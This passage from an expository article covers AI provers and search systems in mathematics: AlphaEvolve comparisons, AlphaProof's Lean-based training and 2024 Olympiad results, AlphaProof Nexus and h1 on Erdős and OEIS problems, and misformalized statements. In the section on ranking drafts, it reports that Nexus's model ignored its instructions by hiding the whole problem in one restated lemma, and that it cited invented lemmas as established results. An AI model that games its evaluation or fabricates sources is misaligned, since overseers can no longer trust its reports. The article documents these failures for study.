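| Largest-to-smallest distance ratio, squared, for 16 points (lower is better) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Uncertainty principle (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Triangle areas among 11 points (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
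| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sampling in rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and repeated sampling did so on four. Sampling in rounds also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published values on four. On the last two problems in the table, both simple methods and ShinkaEvolve were far behind AlphaEvolve, so these results don't show that simple sampling can replace it. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert advice, so its lead on those two problems doesn't prove that its search loop is better either. Gideoni and colleagues also had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and its results vary from run to run.

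On the 16-point problem, repeated sampling from a frozen model, without evolution or training, produced an arrangement slightly better than AlphaEvolve's, which had itself beaten the previous record. The models' training data ended in January 2025, before AlphaEvolve's result became public. The new arrangement was well within the model's practical reach, although nobody had published it.

This fits how search mode works, because the model only has to write a good optimisation program, which then finds the arrangement. In FunSearch's tests, by contrast, a much weaker model that wrote short priority functions never completed the target set without evolution. The evolutionary loop probably matters more when the model is weak or when a solution needs many successive improvements, as with the touching spheres.

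Gideoni and colleagues found that the formulation of a problem mattered more than the search method. When they rewrote the uncertainty problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three methods lowered the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482, a much larger gain than search alone had given, though still above the 0.3283 from earlier work. The prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve reached its earlier circle-packing record in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints and the value of the best known result, but in only one of three runs with a minimal prompt.

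Georgiev and colleagues also found that hints helped AlphaEvolve. On a problem about difference sets, it could not beat the record until they gave it code for a classical construction. For the 64 × 64 grid, they told it that the best arrangement was probably almost symmetric, with most points near the edge. It then found 112 points in a few days, a number that other researchers had predicted but failed to reach in months. On a problem about Nikodym sets, which are close relatives of Kakeya sets, the only hint was that a construction of a certain size existed. AlphaEvolve had not reached that size before, but with the hint it came close immediately and eventually reached it. Such a hint is available only when someone already knows the answer or has a good guess.

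On one of the convolution problems, a cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but could still beat the published bound for a few dollars in total. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Using only expensive models sometimes worked worse than mixing in cheaper ones, perhaps because they added variety.

Much of the credit that the white paper gave to evolution therefore belongs to the language model, the people who formulated the problems, and the evaluator, which even the simplest sampling method needs to pick out its best program. The new records are still counterexamples to the strong form of the narrowing thesis, whichever component deserves the credit. But Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics, where nobody had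 spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They consider it probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

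## AlphaProof: learning to prove from a proof checker

AlphaProof learns from its verifier. When Lean accepts a proof, AlphaProof adjusts its network's weights to make the steps of that proof more likely. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, by contrast, keep their language models frozen. Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), and Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described the method in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

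Earlier provers had also trained on their own successes. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces the use of language models in formal proving back to GPT-f, an OpenAI system for the proof language Metamath, and describes later work that brought the approach to Lean and added reinforcement learning. AlphaProof combined this kind of training with the search method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go.

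### Proof as a game

As a user writes a proof, Lean displays the goals, which are the statements still to be proved, and the facts available for proving them. AlphaProof treats proving as a game in which this display is the state and each action is a tactic, a short command such as "argue by induction" or "simplify". Lean runs the tactic and either rejects it or returns a new list of goals. AlphaProof wins when no goals are left.

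For example, suppose that a and b are whole numbers, that h is the known fact a ≤ b, and that the goal is "a ≤ b and a ≤ b + 1". The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into its two halves. The tactic `exact h` proves the first half, which is the same statement as h. The second half needs a little arithmetic, which the tactic `omega` can do automatically.

Some tactics do much more. In 2020, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly competition for school students, asked for a proof that

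(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · a^a · b^b · c^c · d^d < 1

for real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1. AlphaProof's proof takes two steps. It first applies a library theorem, the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, which gives a^a · b^b · c^c · d^d ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². This is also the usual human idea. What remains is an inequality between polynomials. AlphaProof passes it to `nlinarith`, a tactic that multiplies and adds known inequalities until they yield the goal, together with hints about which expressions to try. Much of the algebra that a student would write out is therefore the work of ordinary software inside Lean.

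AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network reads a state, proposes tactics and estimates how promising the state is. At a new state, the search samples six tactics and has Lean run them, which produces up to six further states. It then returns to the top of the tree of states and works down again, preferring branches with good estimates but giving a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

When a tactic splits a goal into parts, proving one part is useless if another is false. The search therefore gives the split the value of its hardest part, according to *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a set of notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of the system's developers.

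An advantage of this arrangement over training on final answers is that Lean rejects an invalid step immediately, so the search continues only from logically valid steps. A verifier that compares final answers can catch an early mistake in a long solution only at the end, if at all. But a valid step may not help complete the proof, and Lean does not measure whether the search is getting closer.

### Eighty million practice problems

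The network began with ordinary language-model training on 300 billion tokens. It then learned to imitate human-written proofs from about 300,000 pairs of states and tactics in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which is very little data by the standards of language models. AlphaZero could produce as many games as it needed by playing against itself, but a prover needs a supply of theorems to attempt.

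DeepMind obtained these by having a version of Gemini translate about a million mathematical problems from ordinary language into formal statements, a process called auto-formalization. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives a total of about 80 million statements, or some 80 for each original problem. Gemini had to produce only the statements, because finding the proofs was AlphaProof's task.

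Many translations were probably misformalizations, which are formal statements that differ in meaning from the original problem. For example, "every prime greater than 2 is odd" might lose its condition and become "every prime is odd". This is false but still a reasonable exercise, because AlphaProof can disprove it with the counterexample 2, and Lean checks a disproof as strictly as a proof. If the mistranslated statement is true, AlphaProof has a different theorem to practise on. The blog post *alphaproof and the imo* makes the same point, that DeepMind simply needed a lot of problems stated in Lean.

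Mistranslations would cause more trouble for a verifier that matches answers, because it would compare the solution of the altered problem with the answer to the original one and might penalize a correct solution. Some mistranslations make poor practice even for AlphaProof. If the conditions of a statement contradict each other, any conclusion follows, and the network learns only to spot the contradiction.

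Accuracy matters much more when testing whether a prover has solved a particular problem. An audit by Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, cited in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), found systematic differences between the formal statements and the original problems in miniF2F, a widely used collection of formal competition problems. A prover can therefore get credit on such a collection for proving a theorem that differs from the intended problem.

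During the main training run, AlphaProof tried to disprove statements in half of its attempts. Hubert and colleagues list the other settings in their supplement. The program that assigned problems gave those it classed as interesting ten times the weight of undecided ones and a thousand times the weight of fully proved ones, and it gave disproved statements no weight. The proof search for each problem started with a budget of 250 simulations, each of which was one trip down the search tree. Every failure raised the budget for that problem by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000, which a problem would reach after 27 failures.

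Each proof or disproof then became training data. The network learned to propose the tactics that had succeeded and to predict which states were promising. Mathlib still supplied 10% of its training examples. As the network improved, later searches became more effective and could solve harder problems.

A failed search provides no proof to learn from. AlphaProof reduces this problem in two ways. First, the search can find proofs that the network would almost never write in a single attempt, which the network can then learn to produce more readily. Second, the training problems vary greatly in difficulty, so some are usually just hard enough to be useful.

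### Practising on one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to train after it receives the problem. This is a form of test-time training, in which a system updates a model's weights while working on a particular problem. Hubert and colleagues call their version test-time reinforcement learning.

AlphaProof first generates many variants of the target problem, millions according to Hubert and colleagues. It then runs the same loop of search and learning as before, but only on the target and its variants. Each success changes the weights, and the improved network tries the remaining problems again, including the target. The resulting network is specialized for that one problem.

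A problem from the 2024 Olympiad shows why variants might help. It asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive whole number n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers. One possible variant would be to show that even integers work. For such a number the rounding has no effect and the sum is (α/2) · n · (n + 1), which is clearly a multiple of n. Another would be to rule out odd integers, where n = 2 is enough, because the sum is then 3α, an odd number. A network that has solved both still has to deal with all the numbers that aren't whole, but it has already learned how to handle the relevant expressions in Lean.

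Some of the variants are easier than the target, so AlphaProof can succeed on them and improve even while every attempt at the target fails.

The search budget grew faster than in the main run. It started at 125 simulations and doubled after each failure, so it reached 16,000 after seven failures instead of 27. A quarter of the training examples came from Mathlib and the main network's output, presumably to keep the specialized network from losing general skills.

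### More search or more training

The narrowing studies compare a base model with a trained model when both make the same large number of attempts. AlphaProof allows a related comparison between searching longer with a fixed network and training that network further. Hubert and colleagues tested both on two sets of past competition problems, one from the IMO and one from the Putnam, a competition for university students in North America. They measured computation as time on a TPU, Google's specialised AI chip.

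| Subject | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | Test-time training, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| IMO combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| IMO number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
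| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |

These figures don't compare equal amounts of compute. The smallest budget for test-time training, 50 TPU-days, is 100 times the largest budget for search, so plain search might have achieved some of the gain with the same compute.

Going from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours of search multiplies the compute by 360, while going from there to 50 TPU-days of test-time training multiplies it by only 100. Yet in five of the eight subjects, the solve rate rose by more points in the second step than in the first. The difference is clearest in linear algebra, where the longer search gained almost nothing, test-time training then added 11 points, and a tenfold increase in the budget added another 11. In this subject, longer search with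 the fixed network seems to have reached a limit that more training overcame.

In two of the other three subjects, IMO number theory and Putnam algebra, search was still improving quickly, and switching to test-time training helped less. In the third, Putnam geometry, the solve rate fell from 39.5% to 30% with the switch, and even 500 TPU-days did not bring it back to the level of ordinary search. Judging by the percentages, the geometry and linear algebra sets probably contain only about 20 problems each, so solving two more or two fewer would shift a result by around 10 points.

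The table is moderate evidence that training on a verifier's verdicts can extend what a model can solve in practice. It also shows why the narrowing studies may not apply to AlphaProof. Those studies trained models on a fixed set of problems and tested them on others, whereas AlphaProof gets new problems chosen for their closeness to the target. But the comparison starts from the network after its main training run, so it doesn't show whether that run left the network unable to find proofs it could have found before.

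The solve rates also measure only part of a contestant's task. Many competition problems ask for a number or a set and a proof that it is right. Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, the collection used for the IMO figures, includes the answer in the formal statement of such problems, so AlphaProof has to prove the answer but not find it.

### The 2024 Olympiad

IMO contestants get six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2024, DeepMind tried that year's problems with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry program that doesn't use Lean. People first translated the problems into formal language, so a faulty automatic translation could not make a problem easier.

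AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, two in algebra and one in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving its translation. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the four solutions by the competition's rules and gave each full marks. The total of 28 points was in the silver-medal range, one point below gold.

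AlphaProof took up to three days to produce its solutions and spread the computation over many chips, which weakens the comparison with students. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works with Lean, remarked that the students would also have solved far more with that much time. The score shows that AlphaProof could solve problems of this difficulty, but not that it worked as efficiently as a medallist.

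One of its three solutions was to the hardest problem of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. The problem concerns functions f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers. For all x and y, at least one of these two equations must hold:

- f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y
- f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

The task is to find the smallest number c such that, for every such function, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values. The answer is 2. The function f(x) = 2⌈x⌉ − x, where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up, shows that 1 is too small, because f(r) + f(−r) is 0 when r is a whole number and 2 otherwise. For r = 1/2, for instance, the two terms are 3/2 and 1/2. A full solution also requires a proof that no permitted function produces a third value. Gowers, a former gold medallist, said he was very impressed that the program could come up with a non-obvious construction.

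The announcement credited AlphaProof with "determining the answer" as well as proving it. Team member Eric Wieser (2024) confirmed in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion among Lean users, that the team had left a blank for the answer in the formal statement. He added that they had used some technical safeguards on what could go into the blank.

In the problem about α, someone could fill the blank with "the set of all α that have this property". Lean would accept the resulting statement, since every set equals itself, but no judge would accept it as an answer. People or additional rules therefore have to decide whether an answer is informative.

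According to a passage from the later paper, quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model that could also run Python code, suggest hundreds of candidate answers. These included the correct answer for each of the four problems that needed one. The two models together found the answers, and AlphaProof proved all of them except the one to a combinatorics problem.

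None of the three theorems was new to mathematics, since the people who set the problems already had solutions. But the problems were unpublished before the contest, so AlphaProof could not have copied the proofs from its training data. The result shows that a system trained with a property-checking verifier can solve unfamiliar problems. It isn't a counterexample to the strong form of the narrowing thesis, which concerns results beyond what anyone knows.

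A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) reported a gold-medal score of 35 points for a version of Gemini that worked entirely in ordinary language. It needed no translation into Lean, but Lean did not check its proofs, so human graders had to find any mistakes.

### How mathematicians saw the proofs

Lean users who examined the published proofs found them correct but strange. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician and Lean expert, called them "incredibly ugly". One proof begins with induction, a method for showing that a statement holds for all whole numbers, and applies it to the number 12, written as 10 + 2. It then solves the whole problem in the induction's starting case. The remaining step is trivial because its conclusion is the same as its assumption. The induction is unnecessary but valid, so the kernel accepts the proof.

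Kim Morrison, another Lean expert, thought the odd style suggested that AlphaProof had learned more from interacting with Lean than from reading human proofs. This interpretation is reasonable and counts somewhat against the idea that reinforcement learning only makes a model repeat its most typical output. Still, unusual notation departs much less from human practice than an unusual mathematical idea does. For example, the short proof of the 2020 inequality is written strangely, but its main step is standard.

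The style also makes the proofs hard to learn from. DeepMind's Lean experts had to add comments to the 2024 solutions before publishing them. Mathematicians noticed a symmetry in a FunSearch program and used it to find a larger object, but a proof full of pointless steps is less helpful in this way.

Old proofs can also stop working when the software changes. When the mathematician Timothy Chow copied a proof from the paper's supplement and ran it, Lean reported an error. Another user explained that one of the tactics had changed considerably since AlphaProof wrote the proof. The original check is still valid, but anyone who wants to repeat it has to install the right versions of Lean and Mathlib.

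Combinatorics was AlphaProof's weakest area by a wide margin, both at the 2024 Olympiad and on past problems. Combinatorics problems often describe games or arrangements in everyday terms, and one of the developers noted that they are hard even for people to write in Lean. Wieser pointed out that simulating a game many times can suggest a strategy, but a proof has to cover everything an opponent might do. The paper's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), reports that Hubert and colleagues also acknowledge limits on other types of difficult problem and see them as a subject for future research.

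Buzzard doubted that success at the Olympiad would soon matter for research. He argued that Olympiad problems need only a small, well-known set of techniques, and that the interesting conjectures in his own area could not yet even be stated in Lean because nobody had written the necessary definitions. The second objection concerns the verifier's limits more than the model's ability, since a prover can't attempt a question that its proof checker can't represent.

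Morrison thought AlphaProof was much closer to being useful. Mathematicians working on a large problem often come across a smaller statement that looks plausible and would help if it were true. A system that sometimes confirmed such statements would save them a lot of time, even if nobody could follow its proofs.

Buzzard also admitted that his standards were nearly impossible to meet. If a system proved a known theorem, he would suspect it had seen the proof, and if it solved a new competition problem, he would say it had seen all the techniques. That left him with challenges like the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, which would be a ridiculous test. Less famous open questions avoid this dilemma if they can be stated in Lean, and DeepMind later used AlphaProof on hundreds of them.

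## Open Erdős and OEIS problems solved in Lean

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs an online catalogue of more than 1,200 problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Contributors to an open collection, described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), have translated several hundred of them into Lean. A Google DeepMind team ran a new system, AlphaProof Nexus, on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems available in early February 2026. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system solved nine. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work on sequences of whole numbers.

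Nexus combines parts of the earlier systems. A general language model writes the proofs, Lean checks them, an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's selects which attempts to continue, and AlphaProof is available as a tool. All the models stay frozen during the search, so the results bear on the strong form of the narrowing thesis but not the weak one.

### From a draft to a proof

The user supplies a Lean file that states the theorem and has the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should be. Lean still compiles the rest of the file but records that a proof is missing. Markers in the file show which parts the system may edit, and the theorem statement is not one of them.

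Gemini 3.1 Pro then edits the file in small steps. It might divide the theorem into four lemmas, write the argument that derives the theorem from them, and leave `sorry` as a placeholder for each lemma's proof. Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns any errors, so it can confirm that the theorem follows from the lemmas while the lemmas are still unproved.

The model can pass the gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. Nexus inserts a proof directly into the file. A disproof shows that the plan relies on something false. To save computation, Nexus uses AlphaProof's ordinary tree search, usually limited to 400 simulations, rather than the test-time training that AlphaProof needed for its hardest Olympiad problems.

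Each working session, called an episode, allows up to 90 edits and five calls to AlphaProof. At the end, the model writes a short summary, and Nexus stores the draft in a database shared by ten parallel copies of the model. The search on an Erdős problem stopped when a draft had no gaps left, or after 3,000 episodes. A separate program, SafeVerify, then confirmed that each finished proof left the theorem's statement unchanged and used no forbidden axioms.

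### Ranking unfinished proofs

AlphaEvolve's evolutionary search relies on scores, but Lean doesn't score unfinished proofs. Counting the gaps in a proof doesn't help much, since a single gap can contain the entire problem and be much harder to fill than five routine ones.

Nexus therefore has a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, rank seven drafts at a time. It is prompted to favour strategies that could extend to the full theorem, and to distinguish routine gaps from those that are almost impossible to fill. A draft with routine gaps should rank above one that has no gaps but uses an approach that can't lead to the full theorem.

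Nexus turns these rankings into Elo ratings, the kind of rating that chess players have. It estimates a strength λ for each draft, under a statistical model in which the chance that a draft comes first in a group is its strength divided by the total strength of the group. The rating is

1200 + 400 · log₁₀ λ

so a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength, or a 10-in-11 chance of ranking higher in a direct comparison. In an example from the work on Erdős #125, three earlier drafts had ratings of 1480, 1505 and 1520. The best of these would be expected to beat the worst only about 56% of the time.

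To choose the next draft to work on, Nexus takes the 64 with the highest ratings, rescales the ratings to a value q between 0 and 1, and computes

q + 0.2 · √V / (v + 1)

where v is the number of times it has already chosen that draft and V is the total for all 64. Suppose that V is 100. A draft with q = 0.9 that Nexus has chosen nine times scores 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, while an untried draft with q = 0.5 scores 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 and goes first. The formula thus gives every highly rated newcomer an early chance and returns to the strongest drafts later.

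The ratings come from a language model and can overstate how good a draft is. Tsoukalas and colleagues read the top-rated drafts for a sample of the problems that Nexus failed to solve. Many of these drafts moved the whole difficulty into a single helper lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words and had `sorry` for a proof. The model did this despite instructions in the prompt not to. Other drafts relied on lemmas that the model had invented but described as established results from the literature.

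Neither kind of draft could pass as a proof because its file still contained `sorry`. A reader might have accepted the invented citation in a proof written in ordinary language. A misleading rating can waste computation on a hopeless draft, but Lean would still reject a proof of a false theorem.

### Erdős #125

The problem concerns two sets of whole numbers. Set A contains the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, 27, ...), and set B contains the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, 64, ...). A + B is the set of all sums of a number from A and a number from B. The question, open since 1996, is whether A + B has positive lower density, meaning that for all large N, the sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N.

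Nexus proved that the lower density is zero, although simple counting doesn't rule out a positive one. Up to N there are roughly N^0.63 numbers in A and N^0.5 in B, which gives about N^1.13 pairs, more than enough to cover every number.

The proof uses powers of 3 and 4 that are close together, such as 3^5 = 243 and 4^4 = 256. The largest number in A below 243 is 121, and the largest in B below 256 is 85. Two numbers below these limits therefore add up to at most 121 + 85 = 206. Any other sum is at least 243, so no number from 207 to 242 is in A + B.

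Gaps like this one recur throughout the number line. Choose k and m so that 3^k and 4^m are close, and let M be the smaller of the two. By cutting off its last k digits, one can write any number in A as 3^k · a′ + r, where a′ is again in A and r is at most (3^k − 1)/2. In the same way, any number in B is 4^m · b′ + s, where b′ is in B and s is at most (4^m − 1)/3. If the two powers were exactly equal, the sum would be

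M · (a′ + b′) + (r + s)

with r + s at most about M/2 + M/3 = 5M/6. Divide the number line into blocks of length M. A block could contain sums only if its own number, a′ + b′, was in A + B, and even then the last sixth of the block would be empty. The share of sums up to M · N would therefore be at most about five-sixths of the share up to N.

The powers are never exactly equal, which adds an error of up to |4^m − 3^k| · N. But log 4 / log 3 is irrational, so for any N there are powers close enough together to make this error small compared with M. The published proof uses a factor of 0.99 instead of five-sixths, which is enough. For any N, the argument gives a larger number up to which the share of sums is at most 0.99 times the share up to N. Repeating this r times brings the share down to at most 0.99^r, which tends to zero as r grows.

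Tsoukalas and colleagues show part of the search that led to this proof. The model first set the answer to "false" and wrote a draft with a lemma stating that the density was zero. AlphaProof proved the lemmas about the sizes of the sets but failed to prove that one. The model then split it into smaller lemmas, including one about powers that nearly coincide and one about the gaps at those points, and AlphaProof proved them all.

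The share of sums comes arbitrarily close to zero at some points, but nobody knows whether it also keeps rising back to some fixed positive level in between.

### What the totals include

The nine Erdős results come from seven numbered problems, because #12 and #741 each contributed two parts. The answer to the second part of #12 also implies the answer to the first, although Nexus proved them separately. For #138 and #26, Nexus solved a variant rather than the main question, and Erdős never posed the variant of #26.

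Some of the proofs are short enough for a student to follow. The van der Waerden number W(k) in #138 is the smallest N for which every colouring of the numbers 1 to N in red and blue contains k evenly spaced numbers of one colour. For example, W(3) = 9. The question in the variant is whether the difference between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit.

Nexus showed that W(k + 1) is at least W(k) + k. The proof starts with a colouring of the numbers up to W(k) − 1 that has no k evenly spaced numbers of one colour. It then adds k more numbers one at a time, colouring each red unless that would complete k + 1 evenly spaced red numbers, and blue otherwise. This could fail only at a number x that would complete both a red sequence, with step d, and a blue one, with step e. Each sequence must already include another newly added number, so both steps are smaller than k. Going back e steps from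 x along the red sequence, or d steps along the blue one, leads to x − d·e, which would have to be both red and blue, and that is impossible.

Each solved problem cost a few hundred dollars in language-model use, plus about $60 for AlphaProof. These figures exclude failed searches. The team acknowledges that anyone seeking the nine solutions without knowing in advance which problems were solvable would also have to pay for attempts on the other 344.

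The success rate on OEIS conjectures was higher, at 9% against 2.5%, but the two samples aren't comparable. The team included every available Erdős statement, whereas it had Gemini select 500 conjectures from 2,649, with instructions to avoid famous ones and choose good candidates for automated proof. (Eight of the 500 dropped out after an update to Lean.)

One of the 44 proofs is about subsets of the numbers 1 to n whose average is a whole number. For n = 3 there are five, since only {1, 2} and {2, 3} fail among the seven nonempty subsets. The conjecture was that for large n the count is very close to

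(2^(n+1) / n) · (1 + 1/n + 3/n² + 13/n³ + 75/n⁴ + 541/n⁵)

About one in k of the k-element subsets has a sum divisible by k, so the count should be near the sum of C(n, k)/k over all k. The proof shows that this estimate is off by at most 2n · 2^(n/2), which is negligible compared with 2^n, and then works out the sum. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that guessing the formula was a good part of the work and that the conjecture had probably received little attention.

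### Choosing an algorithm together with its proof

Nexus can also search for an object and a proof about it at the same time. The team used this for a convex optimisation question in which one player chooses x to make a function f(x, y) small and the other chooses y to make it large. If both players repeatedly take small steps in the direction that helps them, their choices may never converge. With f = xy, they spiral away from the solution at (0, 0). An anchored version of this method adds a pull towards the starting point, and its behaviour depends on a schedule that sets the parameters at each step.

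Earlier work had proved that the anchored algorithm converges, but at a slower rate than 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The researchers let Nexus edit both the algorithm's schedule and the proof. Nexus found a new schedule and proved that it achieves the 1/t rate.

Lean checked a proof that covers every function of the permitted type. This check did not require a known correct schedule for comparison, so the system could search freely for one. An evaluator like AlphaEvolve's could have tested schedules only on sample functions, with no guarantee for others.

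In other collaborations with mathematicians, Nexus settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years, and proved a conjecture about graphs that the computer program Graffiti had generated in 1996. Even unfinished drafts helped the mathematicians, who could concentrate on the gaps because Lean had checked the rest.

### How much of the system was necessary

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tested simpler versions of Nexus on the nine Erdős problems. In the basic version, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work independently, without rankings, a shared database or AlphaProof. Each copy edits its own file, reads Lean's error messages and leaves notes for its next session. To the team's surprise, this version also solved all nine problems.

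On problems #125 and #138, the full system cost between a fifth and a half as much as the simpler versions without a shared database. On the other problems, it cost roughly twice as much. Adding only AlphaProof to the basic loop made a clear difference on just two of the six problems in the main comparison.

The nine problems were in the test because the full system had already solved them. So the comparison doesn't show whether the basic version could have solved problems the full one missed, or how many of the 353 it would have solved on its own. The costs also vary widely between runs.

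The choice of language model mattered more than the rest of the system. When Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replaced the original model, the basic loop solved none of the nine problems in 100 attempts each. AlphaProof, the only component known to have trained against Lean, also solved none by itself with about 64 hours of TPU time per problem, and it wasn't needed to solve them. But this test used its tree search without test-time training, so it doesn't show what the full AlphaProof system could do.

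Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) took the simple approach further in *h1*. Their harness, also called h1, gives a language model a Lean file, immediate error messages and tools for searching Lean's library. If a submitted proof fails, a second model call condenses the session into a list of proved lemmas and mistakes, and work continues from the current file. The loop runs without a prescribed proof plan until Lean accepts a proof or the budget runs out.

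h1, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, settled eight of 236 open statements from the Formal Conjectures collection. The eight include variants of Erdős #138 and #337, three OEIS conjectures and the existence of a highly entangled quantum state. Two were provable only after people had corrected the statements. Without those two, the success rate is 2.5%, the same as for Nexus on Erdős problems, although the problems and models differ.

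To compare h1 directly with Nexus, Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with the model Nexus used, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the six Erdős problems for which the Nexus team had reported individual results. The table gives averages for five of them.

| System | Attempts that succeeded | Mean cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| Full Nexus | 76% | $317 |
| Basic Nexus, three attempts counted as one | 75.4% | $191 |
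| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

The sixth problem was #125, where all sixteen of h1's attempts failed because Lean timed out. Leaving it out makes h1 look better, but a mean cost per success can't be computed without any successes. The elaborate system still had an advantage on the hardest problem in the set.

A long attempt can also cost less than several short ones. In these experiments, one long h1 attempt reached the 82.5% success rate at an average cost of $138, including failures, while groups of three attempts needed $202. Within one attempt, the model can build on lemmas it has already proved instead of starting over, much as FunSearch's later programs built on earlier ones.

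The wording of the prompts had a large effect. Both teams told their models the story of George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open statistics problems after mistaking them for homework. The h1 prompts also tell the model not to give up because a problem is open, and forbid summaries from calling a problem impossible. On the six Erdős problems, one attempt with these detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts, at the same spending limit per attempt. Models therefore fail to prove some results because they stop trying too soon.

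### Proofs of the wrong statement

Incorrectly formalized statements did little harm in AlphaProof's training, but they matter a great deal for open problems, because an easy proof of the wrong statement can be mistaken for a solution to the open problem.

The word "density" caused trouble in both #125 and #741. The natural density of a set is the limit, as N grows, of its share of the numbers up to N. Some sets have no such limit, such as the numbers with an odd number of binary digits (1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31, and so on). Their share keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, so the set has a lower density of 1/3 and an upper density of 2/3 but no natural density.

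Nexus settled both problems as originally stated in Lean, using natural density. Problem #741 is whether a set A for which A + A has positive density can always be split into two parts that each have the same property. Nexus proved that the answer is no for natural density. Bloom then observed that Erdős had probably meant upper density, and Nexus proved that the answer to that version is yes. The corrected version of #125 uses lower density, and the proof described above settles it.

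Nexus first solved a version of a problem by the mathematician Ben Green about two classes of functions, taking the functions to be real-valued. Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued functions. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and Nexus proved that the counterexample works.

Omitting a condition can make a true statement false. The collection's Lean statement of the Poincaré conjecture lacked a hypothesis, and h1 found a short disproof of it. Mathematicians have known since the 2000s that the conjecture is true, so the error had to be in the Lean version. If the conjecture had still been open, the disproof might have been mistaken for a real result.

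An extra hypothesis makes a theorem easier to prove. The statement of Erdős #124 originally included one by mistake, but Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved the statement without using it, so the proof didn't depend on the mistake.

Contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations in the collection, according to *Formal Conjectures*. At least 83% were translation errors, where the written problem was clear but the Lean version misstated it. In other cases, the written problem left something unstated or was itself wrong. Erdős #978, for instance, asks whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that no (k − 2)th power of a prime divides. People trying to formalize it found that it needed several more conditions. For example, if every value of a polynomial of degree 5 were a multiple of 8, then 2³ would divide every value and the answer would trivially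 be no.

People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to the collection. Contributors are also encouraged to prove test lemmas, which are simple facts that should hold if the definitions are right, and the collection now has 2,144 of them. Nexus had to prove such lemmas for each OEIS sequence before it could attempt the conjecture. For the subsets with whole-number averages, a correct definition gives 1, 2 and 5 for n = 1, 2 and 3. A definition that also counted the empty set would give 2, 3 and 6 and fail the test.

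Test lemmas catch faulty definitions, but a statement can use correct definitions and still differ from the intended problem, as with density. Provers are a useful second check. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove statements in the collection. When it succeeds on an open problem, the statement is usually misformalized, so a quick machine proof is reason to suspect the formalization. The Nexus team had experts compare each solved Erdős statement with the original problem, and counted OEIS proofs only after a manual review.

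### Whether the results were new

Even when the formal statement is correct, a Lean proof doesn't show that the problem was previously unsolved. A catalogue lists a problem as open when nobody has reported a solution to its editors, but one may already exist in a paper on another subject.

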